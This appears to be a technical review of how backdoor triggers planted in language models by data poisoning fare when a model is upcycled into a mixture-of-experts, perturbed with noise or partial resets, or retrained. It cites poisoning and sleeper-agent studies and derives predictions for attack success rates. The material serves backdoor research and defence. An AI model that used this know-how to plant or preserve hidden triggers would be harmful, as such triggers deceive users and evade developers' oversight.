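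At full scale, He and colleagues upcycled the 15-billion-parameter model and trained it on a trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the dense model, trained further on the same data, scored 65.3. The model with 64 small experts scored 66.2, and one with eight full-size experts, two of them used per token, scored 67.6 but used more computation than the other two. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's open-source training library, now includes the method, and its 2026 report documents the same grouping, weight scaling and softmax order.

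### Overlapping subsets of hidden units

Experts can also hold overlapping subsets of the parent's hidden units. Suppose each of 20 experts takes a random half of the units, independently of the others. The chance that a given unit is missing from all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so almost every unit that carries a trigger would end up in at least one expert.

But only the selected experts contribute to the output. If two experts run, a given unit is missing from both with probability 1/4, present in exactly one with probability 1/2, and in both with probability 1/4. If each selected expert has a weight of 1/2, doubling the experts' outputs keeps the unit's average contribution equal to its original amount. In the three cases, the unit then contributes nothing, its original amount, or twice that amount.

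A trigger that depends on one unit would thus fail on about a quarter of the possible pairs of experts. A trigger spread equally over 1,000 units would barely change, because the gains and losses average out and the total typically varies by only about 2%. With twelve experts per token, the chance that a given unit is missing from all of them falls to 1 in 4,096. Coverage across the whole layer is therefore a poor guide to the ASR, and predicting it requires knowing which experts run on triggered prompts.

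### An expert that every token uses

Weight scaling does not always help. Mirvakhabova and colleagues implemented He and colleagues' method but left it out because it lowered accuracy. Compared with He and colleagues' models, theirs were smaller, handled images as well as text, and included a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing.

The shared expert may explain the difference. The Megatron Core report gives a formula for one such design in which the shared expert's output joins the routed experts' output at full weight. If the shared expert S and all the routed experts start as full copies of the parent's layer, the result is

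S(x) + Σ pᵢ F(x) = (1 + s) F(x).

Renormalizing the routed weights to sum to one makes upcycling exact if the layer has no shared expert. If the layer has a shared expert copied from the parent, its output is twice the parent's.

Mirvakhabova and colleagues tested a layout with 16 quarter-size experts, eight per token. With a uniform router, the routed experts would supply an eighth of the parent's output. If the shared expert started as a full copy, the total would be 1.125 times the parent's output without weight scaling and twice with it, so scaling would have made the mismatch much larger. This is only a possible explanation, since they mention the result as an implementation detail and do not investigate its cause.

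A developer can restore the scale in several ways, and they place the trigger differently:

| Starting weights | Output when s = 1 | Where the layer's part of the trigger acts |
|---|---|---|
| Full shared copy, full routed copies | 2F | Both paths, each at full strength |
| Both with halved output matrices | F | Both paths, each at half strength |
| Full shared copy, routed output matrices set to zero | F | Shared path only |

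Zeroing the output matrices of the routed experts has the same effect as zeroing those of an inserted block. It is also exact for any value of s and for tokens that reach no routed expert.

A shared expert can contain only some of the dense layer's hidden units, in which case it keeps only the part of the trigger that those units carry. Shravan cites work by Liao and colleagues (2025) that converted a 7-billion-parameter dense model into a shared general expert and a set of specialists cut from its feed-forward layers.

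Some developers leave out shared experts. He and colleagues did so because, in models with the same amount of computation, adding them gave about the same accuracy as routing each token to more ordinary experts. The choice could matter more for a trigger than for accuracy, because a router can steer triggered tokens away from an ordinary expert but not from a shared one.

### From few experts to many

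A model that already has experts can also grow by adding more of them. LightningLM ended with 460 routed experts, and each token uses twelve of them. Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of growth in more detail in *EMO*. They started with eight experts per layer and doubled the number four times, to 128, during training on 1.92 trillion tokens. Each token used eight routed experts throughout, so the active parameters per token stayed at 1.1 billion while the total grew to 9.6 billion.

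The growing model's final loss was 1.017. A model with 128 experts from the start reached 0.994, but the growing model used 10% fewer GPU hours. Its loss jumped at each expansion and recovered within roughly 10,000 steps, or about 80 billion tokens.

In their main runs, Jin and colleagues kept the old experts' weights and randomly initialised the new experts and their router weights. They also reset the router biases, which balance the load between experts. The router still selects eight experts per token, but now from both the old and the random ones. Before the first expansion, every token used all eight old experts, so each random expert selected after it replaces an old expert's contribution.

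Jin and colleagues also tried copying existing experts and router weights when they expanded from 16 experts to 32. Of the three methods they compared, this one caused the largest jump in loss, although the loss then settled fastest. All three methods ended with nearly the same loss.

The jump after copying occurs because each new expert has the same router score as its original. If the router chose the experts ranked 1 to 8 before expansion, it now chooses those ranked 1 to 4 and their four copies, and the experts ranked 5 to 8 drop out.

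Suppose the eight original experts had equal weights of 1/8, and a trigger depended on one of them. After copying, that expert and its twin would have a combined weight of 1/4 if the expert ranked in the top four, and 0 if it did not. That layer's contribution to the trigger would therefore double or disappear. Jin and colleagues did not test whether this displacement caused the jump in loss, so that explanation remains a derivation.

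Setting a new expert's output to zero would not preserve the function either, because the router could still pick that expert in place of an old one. Copying preserves the function if the developer also doubles the number of experts that each token uses and renormalizes their weights, but this doubles the layer's computation. The developer can also preserve the function by setting the new experts' router biases so low that the router never picks them, but then they receive no tokens and cannot learn.

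If the old experts' weights are unchanged, the experimenter can check for dilution at step zero by blocking the new experts and restoring the old router biases, which recovers the parent model exactly.

### Predictions for triggers in upcycled models

These predictions are again derivations, since nobody appears to have counted planted responses before and after upcycling.

**Exact upcycling should copy the trigger into every expert.** Upcycling is exact when each expert is a full copy of the parent's feed-forward layer, the selected weights sum to one, and no tokens are dropped. The ASR at step zero should then equal the parent's, even if the router is random. Each expert holds everything that the parent's feed-forward layer contributed to the trigger, so an experimenter could disable 30 of a layer's 32 experts without changing the response, as long as the router renormalizes the weights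 of the remaining two. In BADMOE, disabling the two targeted experts removed the response completely. If disabling a few experts lowers the ASR of a newly upcycled model, the experimenter should check the renormalization before concluding that those experts store the trigger. Methods that add noise or re-initialize part of each expert, such as Drop-Upcycling, are not exact.

Incorrect scaling should dilute the feed-forward part of a trigger, most strongly when the converted layers produce the response. Komatsuzaki and colleagues' T5 layout converts every second block, starting with the second, so it includes the last block when the number of blocks is even. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the last feed-forward layer turns the trigger signal into French words. Converting only the upper half of such a model would leave the early layers that detect the trigger unchanged, but would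 expose the layer that produces the response to any scaling error.

Upcycling should copy any part of the trigger stored in attention once, unchanged. Adding experts does not duplicate attention heads, so a trigger that depends on a single head is no better protected against damage to that head than it was in the parent. The head's weights stay the same, but its input changes if an earlier layer has the wrong scale, so a change in the head's behaviour at step zero is evidence of an error in an earlier layer.

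A trigger should depend more on routing after fine-grained upcycling than after upcycling with full copies. Each small expert is a shard that holds only some of the trigger's hidden units, and the planted response may need several shards together. Virtual groups guarantee that a token gets a complete set of shards only while the matching router weights stay equal. Different shards produce different gradients for the router, so training can make those weights diverge. A token might then get two copies of one shard and none of another, even if every expert still holds its original piece of the trigger.

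**A full shared expert should keep a path that routing cannot remove.** The strength of that path depends on how the developer restored the scale. If the output matrices were halved, the shared path alone supplies only half of the feed-forward contribution, which for trigger A would reduce the planted token's lead from 3 logits to 0.5 and its probability from 95% to 62%. If the routed experts were zeroed, the shared path initially supplies the full contribution. Neither method protects the trigger from changes to the shared expert's weights once training resumes.

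The effect of adding more experts should depend on whether the existing ones have specialized. Immediately after exact upcycling, all the experts are interchangeable, so copying them again and renormalizing the weights should leave the ASR unchanged. After the experts have specialized, the same operation can push the ones that carry the trigger out of the selected set. Two models with the same final number of experts could therefore differ in ASR if one was expanded before specialization and the other after.

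## Noise and partial re-initialization after copying

Exact copies that always receive the same gradients stay identical, so the added units or experts learn nothing that the originals don't. To make the copies differ, developers often add noise or replace some of the copied weights with random ones, and either change can damage a planted trigger.

### When copies separate on their own

Dropout or an uneven split of the outgoing weights can separate identical units without added noise. When training has no such randomness, Chen and colleagues add noise to the incoming weights of every copy except the first.

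Dropout isn't always an option. Shravan set it to zero in every reversible model in the LightningLM family. A reversible network saves memory by recomputing its activations during the backward pass, and random dropout masks would make the recomputed activations differ from the originals.

Copied experts can also diverge because the router sends them different tokens. An expert's gradient is a sum over the tokens it processed, each weighted by its routing weight. Two copies get the same gradient only if they process the same tokens with the same weights, which a random router makes unlikely. Copied experts therefore don't strictly need noise to diverge, but they can be slow to specialize.

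Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, examined routing in a model with eight copied experts per layer. When they balanced the load within each layer, the router used the experts almost equally for Japanese, English and code in every layer except the last. When they balanced it only across the whole model, the router always chose the same two experts and made little use of the others.

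### How far noise moves one unit

Suppose a copied unit has incoming weights u and receives the vector x, so its input is u · x. If a developer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, the input becomes

(u + ε) · x = u · x + ε · x.

The last term is a sum of independent Gaussians, so its standard deviation is σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length (norm) of the input vector. RMSNorm with a scale of one gives a vector of width 4,096 a norm of √4096 = 64, so with σ = 0.01 the noise in the unit's input has a standard deviation of 0.64. Because this norm grows with width, the same σ disturbs a wide model more than a narrow one.

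In one baseline, Nakamura and colleagues added noise of about this size, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to half the weights of each feed-forward layer. For a unit in their 1.5-billion-parameter parent, which has a width of 2,048, this again gives a shift of about 0.02 × √1024 = 0.64.

Averaging over the copies reduces the error. When r copies each have independent noise and 1/r of the original outgoing weight, the error in their combined output is 1/√r of the error from a single noisy unit, provided the shifts are small enough for the activation function to be nearly linear. Chen and colleagues' rule reduces the error slightly more, to √(r − 1)/r, because it leaves the first copy exact. For two copies, the factor is 0.5 instead of 0.71.

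Averaging works less well when the shifts are large. Suppose a ReLU detector receives an input of 1 on triggered prompts and −0.5 on ordinary ones, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.64 shifts each input. A noisy copy has about a 6% chance of not activating on a given triggered prompt and a 22% chance of activating on a given ordinary one. Adding more copies does not remove the second error, because ReLU keeps the upward shifts and cuts off the downward ones, so the average activation on ordinary prompts approaches 0.08 instead of 0. Noise could therefore cause some planted responses without the trigger and some missed responses when it is present.

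### Why a trigger can fail before accuracy drops

The combined noise from all the units changes the logits of the possible next tokens. Suppose the change in the planted token's lead over its nearest rival has a standard deviation of 1 logit across random draws of the noise. A planted token that led by 0.5 logits in the parent would lose its lead in 31% of draws. A 2-logit lead would be lost in 2.3% of draws, and a 5-logit lead in fewer than one in a million.

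Ordinary accuracy is an average over many tokens in unrelated contexts. One draw of noise makes some predictions worse and others better, and it leaves most predictions unchanged where the top token is well ahead of the alternatives. Triggered prompts all contain the trigger and rely on the same detector, so noise that weakens the response to one will probably weaken the response to most of the others. The ASR could therefore collapse in one grown model and stay unchanged in another that differs only in its random seed, while ordinary accuracy barely moves in either. An experimenter needs to test several noise seeds to detect this variation.

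The parent's ASR doesn't measure how close the trigger is to failing. If the model always picks the most probable token, a planted token that leads the runner-up by 0.1 logits gives the same ASR as one that leads by 5, so the experimenter should record the lead itself. A strongly trained trigger will usually have a larger lead, because the training loss keeps falling as the planted token's probability rises, even after that token ranks first.

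### Resetting whole hidden units

Drop-Upcycling (Nakamura et al.) replaces part of each copied expert with random weights. For each expert separately, it picks a random share of the hidden units and replaces all their weights with Gaussian values that have the same mean and standard deviation as the weights they replace. The other units keep their trained weights, and the attention layers and embeddings are exact copies.

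The method resets the same units in all three matrices of a gated feed-forward layer (gate, value and output). When it resets half the units, the other half keep all their trained weights. If it picked half the units separately for each matrix, only one unit in eight would do so.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the upcycled models on 500 billion tokens and averaged their scores on twelve Japanese and English tasks. The dense parents, which had 152 million and 1.5 billion parameters, scored 13.3 and 32.5.

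| How the eight experts start | Score, 152M parent | Score, 1.5B parent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model starts from random weights | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Noise on half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Half the hidden units reset | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All the hidden units reset | 18.9 | 38.9 |

They also compared reset ratios of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 over 150 billion tokens. The lower nonzero ratios did well early on, but 0.5 overtook them and gave the best long-term results at both sizes. The two highest ratios made it harder to transfer what the parent had learned. At the largest scale, an upcycled 3.7-billion-parameter model with a ratio of 0.5 scored 44.4, while a dense 13-billion-parameter model scored 44.5. The upcycled model used about a quarter of the dense model's training compute, or roughly 63% counting its parent's training.

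The models in the last row of the table had every hidden unit reset, which discards everything the parent's feed-forward layers had learned, yet they ended training with better scores than models with exact copies. Ordinary scores after long training are therefore very weak evidence of how much of the parent's feed-forward computation survived, including any part of a trigger stored there.

It is less clear how much training Drop-Upcycling needs. Mirvakhabova and colleagues say its benefits usually appear only after more training than instruction tuning provides. But in their test with Qwen2-1.5B and four experts, its average benchmark score was 37.57, against 36.17 for exact copies. About two-thirds of that difference came from a single benchmark, so the result is only weak evidence against their claim. Still, a developer with a modest training budget might reasonably choose to reset weights.

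### The chance that a feature survives

The effect of a reset on a trigger depends on how many hidden units the trigger needs. Suppose a layer has eight experts, two of which are selected for each token, and half the units in every expert are reset. A feature that depends on one unit is missing from both selected experts with probability (1/2)² = 0.25, and from all eight with probability (1/2)⁸ = 1/256. A feature that needs four units together survives in a given expert with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The probability that at least one of the eight experts keeps all four units is 1 − (15/16)⁸, or about 0.40.

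| Where the feature survives whole | One unit | Four units |
|---|---|---|
| A given expert | 50% | 6.25% |
| At least one of the two selected experts | 75% | 12% |
| At least one of the eight experts | 99.6% | 40% |

These figures assume that each expert draws its reset units independently of the others, as Drop-Upcycling does. They also treat the four units within an expert as independent. Drop-Upcycling resets a fixed number of units, but with thousands of units this changes the probabilities by less than 0.1%. The figures also assume that the router chooses experts without regard to which units they kept, which is reasonable for a random router at step zero, but training could make it false. Finally, the figures cover a single layer, so a trigger that needs intact units in several converted layers is more likely to fail.

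Four units may not have to be in the same expert. A layer adds up the outputs of its hidden units and those of its selected experts, so two units in one expert and two in the other could still work together. If the two experts have equal routing weights, each unit would contribute only half its original amount. Whether that is enough depends on the planted token's lead.

A reset at this ratio halves each unit's average contribution. An expert is as likely to keep a given unit as when experts hold random halves of the hidden units, but here nothing scales the outputs up to compensate. A trigger spread over many units would therefore weaken to about half strength, while a one-unit trigger could work fully on some pairs of experts and fail on others. The reset units also add random output.

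Even when a trigger fails, most of its trained weights usually remain somewhere in the layer. An experimenter could search the eight experts for an intact copy of each hidden unit and rebuild the parent's layer from those copies. For four units, the chance of finding an intact copy of every one is (255/256)⁴, or 98.4%. If the ASR returned after this reconstruction, the trigger would count as diluted under the definition used here.

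### Diversity without disturbing the dense layer

*SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes the experts different while staying close to the parent's function. It keeps a full copy of the dense feed-forward layer as a shared expert, and its routed experts contribute almost nothing at first. SPRI uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the parent's output matrix into a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. Each routed expert copies the parent's gate and value matrices, but its output matrix contains only one group of these pieces. SPRI then scales that matrix down to about a thousandth of the original's overall magnitude and adds a little noise so that experts sharing a group differ.

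Shan and colleagues tested the method on a small speech-recognition model, Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, which they trained to translate English speech into 15 languages. They replaced every fourth feed-forward layer in the decoder with one shared expert and eight routed experts, two of which are selected per token. The table gives the KL divergence from the original dense model's output, the diversity of the experts, and the BLEU score after training (a measure of overlap with a reference translation).

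| Starting method | Divergence | Diversity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

Fine-tuning the dense model without enlarging it gave a BLEU of 19.66, so SPRI was the only one of the four that improved on it.

The divergence of 1.64 for exact copies is surprising, because copying a layer should not change its output. A fully copied shared expert doubles the output when the routed weights sum to one, and this probably explains the divergence, since every method in the comparison except SPRI combines such an expert with routed experts at full scale. This is an inference from Shan and colleagues' equations and setup. Their appendix describes how they measured divergence but does not mention the doubling. Halving the output matrices of both the shared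 and the routed experts would test the explanation. If it is right, the divergence should fall close to zero.

If the inference is right, the comparison does not show that exact copying preserves function poorly. The doubling would also explain why noisy copies have the same figure, because its effect would be much larger than that of the noise. SPRI avoids the problem because its routed experts contribute very little at first.

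The Drop-Upcycling result may not represent the usual version of that method. Shan and colleagues define diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between the routed experts' output matrices. If each expert independently keeps half its units, any two experts share about a quarter of them, so diversity should be about 75%. A value of 99.99% probably means that the reset was far more drastic or that the replacement weights were much larger than the originals. Either could explain much of the 4.93 divergence.

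It is also unclear how well these divergences describe step zero. Shan and colleagues say they measured divergence at several points during training, but the table does not show which point its values come from. The values for exact and noisy copies match, which suggests they were measured at the start, before training could separate the copies. However, SPRI's 0.12 looks too high for routed experts with output matrices a thousandth of the original size, so it may have been measured after some training. The sample size is uncertain too, because Shan and colleagues describe 1,000 validation examples but only ten batches of one example each.

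SPRI's low divergence is weak evidence that a trigger would survive. If the figures are in nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average change in a single token's probabilities only to √(0.12/2), or about 24 percentage points, and the divergence was measured on ordinary speech with no planted trigger. SPRI's construction is better evidence than its divergence score, because the shared expert keeps the whole feed-forward part of the trigger at its original strength and the routed experts add almost nothing.

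Using SVD does not guarantee a good start. When Shravan converted LightningLM's dense model, he tried initializing the routed experts with overlapping subsets of hidden units, Drop-Upcycling and an SVD-based method. He chose the subsets and reports that the SVD version started with a nearly random loss, although the figures come from session records rather than saved logs. SPRI's much smaller routed output may matter more than its decomposition.

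### Resetting single weights beside an intact expert

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, built models with 16 routed experts per layer from SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M. In each routed expert, they replaced each weight with probability 0.55, drawing the new values from a Gaussian with the original matrix's mean and standard deviation. They left the shared expert as an exact copy of the dense layer.

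Although a reset ratio of 0.55 is close to Drop-Upcycling's 0.5, choosing individual weights to reset leaves practically no hidden unit intact. A unit in the SmolLM2 model has 576 incoming weights in each input matrix, and the chance that all of them survive is essentially zero. Every unit keeps a random 45% of its weights. If the replacement weights average about zero, the unit's input keeps about 45% of its original value on average, plus a random part.

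In a gated layer, this loss affects the gate, the value and the output weight. If the gate is roughly linear, the unit keeps about 9% (0.45³) of its original contribution on average. Drop-Upcycling at a ratio of 0.55 would keep 45%. Two recipes with the same reset ratio could therefore damage a trigger to very different degrees, so researchers should record whether the reset applies to whole units or single weights.

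The shared expert changes the outcome because every token still passes through the parent's complete feed-forward computation. Javat and Kazakov add the shared expert's output at full weight to the routed output. The shared expert keeps all of the trigger's weights, and the routed experts add a partly random signal to its output. The ASR could still change at step zero, but removing the routed output from every layer would recover the parent exactly. Javat and Kazakov designed these models to study how routing decisions depend on earlier layers, and did not measure how much of the parent's behaviour the conversion preserved.

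### Predicted dose-response

These predictions are derivations, since no experiment appears to have varied noise or reset ratios while measuring a planted trigger.

A trigger should still be copied when the noise is small. Its attack success rate (ASR) should stay within the preset margin as long as the noise shifts the planted token's lead by much less than the lead itself. Triggers with a narrow lead, or with a detector concentrated in a few units, should fail first. With Chen and colleagues' version of the operator, an experimenter can undo the damage at step zero by removing the noisy copies and restoring each original unit's full outgoing weight. This recovers the parent network, so a trigger that failed because of the noise would count as diluted.

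Partial resetting should dilute the trigger in proportion to the reset ratio. The table assumes eight experts, two of them selected with equal weights, no shared expert, and reset units that add nothing on average. The last column is for the earlier scaling example's trigger A, which relies on the feed-forward layers.

| Share of units reset | Average feed-forward contribution left | One-unit feature missing from both selected experts | Probability of the planted token |
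|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 6% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 56% | 32% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 12% |

The last column applies to a trigger spread over many units. For a trigger that depends on one unit, the ASR should vary much more between grown models, because each draw determines which experts keep the unit. The average ASR over many draws should still fall as the reset ratio rises.

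**Full resetting should overwrite only the components it touches.** A ratio of 1 with no shared copy removes the feed-forward part of the trigger from the converted layers, but the embeddings, attention heads and unconverted layers keep their weights. In a model like Gaperon, the early attention heads could still gather information about the trigger words after the reset erased what the layer that produces the French response had learned. Retraining might then restore the response faster than in a model that never had it, because only part of the mechanism would have to be learned again. The trigger as a whole would count as masked, even though the reset had overwritten its feed-forward part.

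A trigger that relies on attention, like trigger B in the same example, could even strengthen as the reset ratio rises, if the changed inputs do not disrupt its attention heads.

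## What training after growth does to the trigger

A trigger that an operator copied exactly can still fade once training resumes. Clean text almost never contains the trigger string, so most of the fading is a side effect of learning other things. It should be fastest for triggers that share many components with ordinary language.

### Gradient, decay and drift

Take a ReLU hidden unit that is active only on triggered prompts, with input x and incoming weights u. If v is the vector it writes to the residual stream and r the direction that most favours the planted response, as before, the unit contributes

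c = φ(u · x) (v · r).

Further training can change c in three ways. Gradients from clean text can alter u and v, weight decay can shrink them, and changes in other layers can alter x or r (drift). This breakdown and the figures that follow from it are derivations.

**Direct gradient.** As in a widened layer, clean text does not activate a unit that responds only to the trigger, so the unit gets no gradient from it. A unit that is also active on ordinary text gets a gradient from almost every batch, and these updates may weaken the planted response or, by chance, strengthen it.

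Many units fall in between, because clean text rarely activates them. Under plain gradient descent, they move in proportion to how often that happens. Adam moves them further, because it divides each weight's average recent gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. After thousands of steps without a gradient, that estimate is close to zero. With common settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999), one isolated gradient then moves the weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, almost regardless of the gradient's size. A weight with a steady gradient moves by about one learning rate per step. A unit that clean text activates once in 10,000 steps is therefore still well protected, but it can move about 0.3% as far as a steadily trained one, rather than the 0.01% expected from its activation rate alone.

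**Weight decay** shrinks weights even when they receive no gradient. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a silent unit keeps 97% of each weight after 3,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. Because both u and v shrink, the unit's contribution falls to 94% of its original size after 3,000 steps and 14% after 100,000. Decay alone therefore has little effect in short runs but a large one in long runs. If the learning rate falls to zero along a cosine curve, its average is half the peak, and the unit keeps 61% of each weight after 100,000 steps.

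Drift in other layers can weaken a trigger even if its own weights never change. If u · x and v · r each fall by 20%, the unit's contribution falls to 64% of its original value. Using a rare trigger word does little to prevent this, because the tokenizer usually splits the word into pieces that also occur in ordinary text, and training keeps updating the embeddings of those pieces.

An experimenter who saves the weights at step zero can roughly separate the three causes. Restoring the saved u and v in the trained model removes the effects of gradients and decay. Feeding the unit its step-zero inputs removes the effect of drift in earlier layers. The learning-rate schedule determines how much decay alone would have shrunk the weights, so any other change in them came from gradients.

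### How triggers fade in models that were not enlarged

Souly and colleagues measured how the attack success rate (ASR) declined in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model that they did not enlarge. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway checkpoint and added poisoned examples until almost every triggered prompt made it switch to German. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens, at 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch), and the ASR fell slowly.

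The shape of the decline depended on how Souly and colleagues had planted the trigger. They compared three mixtures of clean and poisoned batches, all of which had brought the ASR close to 100%. One trigger faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, or about 6.3 billion tokens. Ranking two triggers, or two growth operators, after a short run could therefore give the wrong order. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which mixture produces the longest-lasting trigger.

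In another run without growth, they gave a nearly finished Pythia model five fully poisoned batches and completed the remaining 995 steps of its schedule on clean text, about 2.1 billion tokens. The ASR declined roughly logarithmically. On such a curve, it loses as many points between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so an experimenter should measure often just after growth and less often later. The learning rate was at its lowest in this run, so a developer who raises it again after enlarging a model should expect a faster decline.

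Before the clean training, some strings that resembled the trigger also made the model switch to German. The training soon removed this side effect but weakened the response to the real trigger slowly, so the behaviour became more selective as it faded.

Fine-tuning removed triggers much more thoroughly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again without enlarging it, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples brought the ASR close to zero. These experiments differ from the Pythia runs in the model, the planted behaviour and the learning rate, so they do not isolate the effect of the data. Instruction tuning may be more effective because it trains the model on answers to requests, the same kind of output that the trigger changes, and so alters more of the components involved.

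Training that opposes the planted response can suppress it even when the trigger never appears in the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model, still at its original size, on 2,000 German questions with English answers. None contained the trigger, but the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The data taught the model not to write German where it otherwise might, so the gradient acted directly on the components that produce the planted response. An experimenter therefore has to check that "clean" data neither contains the trigger nor trains against the response.

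Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found a similar fall in coding agents that they did not enlarge. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised tuning, the ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After subsequent reinforcement learning, it was 7%, 20% and 8%. They tested 100 triggered prompts, so changes of one point are well within sampling error.

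### A trigger that appears to survive everything

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report much higher figures after clean post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. None of the models was grown. The planted response was a command chosen by the attacker. The two triggers were an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name and a rare string of characters.

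The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the final figures were 51.9% and 4.0%. All these models learned the trigger from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose. A second poison design, which used imitation dialogues, installed a much weaker trigger. Models trained without poison never produced the command, so the response came from the poisoned documents.

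The large gap between the two triggers already existed after supervised tuning, so it reflects how well each trigger worked then, not how quickly each faded later. The file-path result also counts against the rule that only rare, silent triggers last. File paths are common in an agent's ordinary work, so this trigger probably shares components with clean tasks, yet the later stages barely weakened it. Sharing components can evidently preserve a trigger as well as weaken it.

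These results conflict less with those of Zhan and colleagues than the headline figures suggest, because the two groups counted differently. Zhan and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt. If a model produces the response with probability p on every attempt and every prompt, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)³².

If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 93%. A trigger that looks nearly gone in one attempt can therefore look almost intact in 32. Prompts usually differ in how often they succeed, so the average rate per attempt behind the 92.7% could be well above 8%, though the figure alone doesn't show this. Comparisons between a parent and its grown model should use the same number of attempts for both.

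Hu and colleagues also found that the attack success rate was low straight after pretraining and rose during supervised tuning, even though the tuning data contained no poison. They attribute this to the base model not having learned the chat template used in the test. A grown base model could likewise still have its trigger but appear to have lost it because the model hasn't learned the test format.

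Evidence that triggers can outlast later training dates back at least to *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues planted two kinds of triggered behaviour in Claude models without enlarging them. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the behaviours persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and those trained with hidden chains of reasoning. Supervised tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller models.

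### Does extra capacity protect old behaviour?

Hu and colleagues' larger models ended with higher ASRs, but this doesn't show that growing a model would help it keep a trigger, because each model was already full size when it was first trained on poisoned data. The larger models may have learned the trigger better in the first place, whereas a grown model inherits whatever its small parent learned.

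In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied how networks of different widths reuse their units. They trained image classifiers with two hidden layers, first for 30,000 steps on images with random labels, then for 120,000 steps mostly on correctly labelled images. After each phase, they listed the most active hidden units, and they compared the lists with the Jaccard index. The lists generally overlapped less in wider networks. None of the networks grew during training.

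Using different units did not preserve the early behaviour. By the end of the second phase, accuracy on the original random labels had dropped in networks of every size. The design caused some of this forgetting, because every fourth step of the second phase trained the network on a new set of random labels through the same output layer. A planted trigger would not normally face such direct competition. The result still shows that low overlap among the most active units is poor evidence that the early behaviour will survive.

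A network that is large from the start has many spare units while it learns the early task, so it can store a trigger in some and leave others almost unused. A grown network starts as a small parent that has to fit the trigger and everything else into fewer units, so the trigger is more likely to share units with ordinary language. Growing the network later does not separate them. Copying every unit duplicates the shared ones and adds no idle ones, while padding with zeros adds idle units but leaves the trigger mixed with ordinary features in the old ones.

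Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) provide a more direct test in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, because they enlarged a trained model. They adapted Llama-3.1-8B to law and biomedicine with 393,000 training examples per domain and measured forgetting on ten general benchmarks, but they did not plant a trigger.

| Model | Weights trained | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before adaptation | None | 67.8 |
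| Dense model | All | 51.6 |
| Mixture of copied experts | All | 52.8 |
| Dense model with inserted blocks, as in *LLaMA Pro* | New blocks only | 66.9 |

Adding experts barely reduced the forgetting. The dense model lost 16.2 points and the upcycled one lost 15.0. The model with inserted blocks also had extra parameters, but its original blocks stayed frozen, and it lost only 0.9 points. In this experiment, forgetting therefore depended far more on which weights the developer trained than on how many the model had. Adding experts probably helped so little because ordinary training doesn't reserve them for new material. If the router spreads legal and medical text over all the experts, training changes all of them.

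Glocker and colleagues' widened model did appear to forget less English, but unlike a trigger, English was a skill it still practised.

### What inherited weights carry forward

Training data hardly ever contains examples that confirm or contradict triggers, which makes triggers an unusual kind of inherited behaviour. Two studies of other inherited behaviours give some idea of what happens when the data does contain such examples, though neither study enlarged its models.

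In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) compared two ways of training a sequence of small language models, either starting each model from the previous model's weights or restarting from the same pretrained weights each time. Every model trained on a mixture of fresh text and text written by its predecessor, all about 2,000 fictional people and the cities they live in. The table shows what the models answered after several generations when 30% of the text was fresh.

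| | Inherited weights | Restarted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, if nobody ever moves | 65% | 19% |
| Correct, if 40% move each generation | 28% | 12% |
| Outdated, if 40% move each generation | 21% | 8% |

Inheriting weights preserved true and outdated facts alike. A trigger might last longer than an outdated fact because no new text corrects it, but the predecessor's text kept repeating the old facts and would not repeat a trigger in the same way. Inheriting weights also does not reliably preserve what a model has learned about things that rarely appear in its training text. In a second experiment, on recent abstracts of scientific papers, the inheriting models' prediction error on rare words was 0.83 nats per word higher than that of models trained only on fresh text, while the restarted models' error was 0.48 nats higher.

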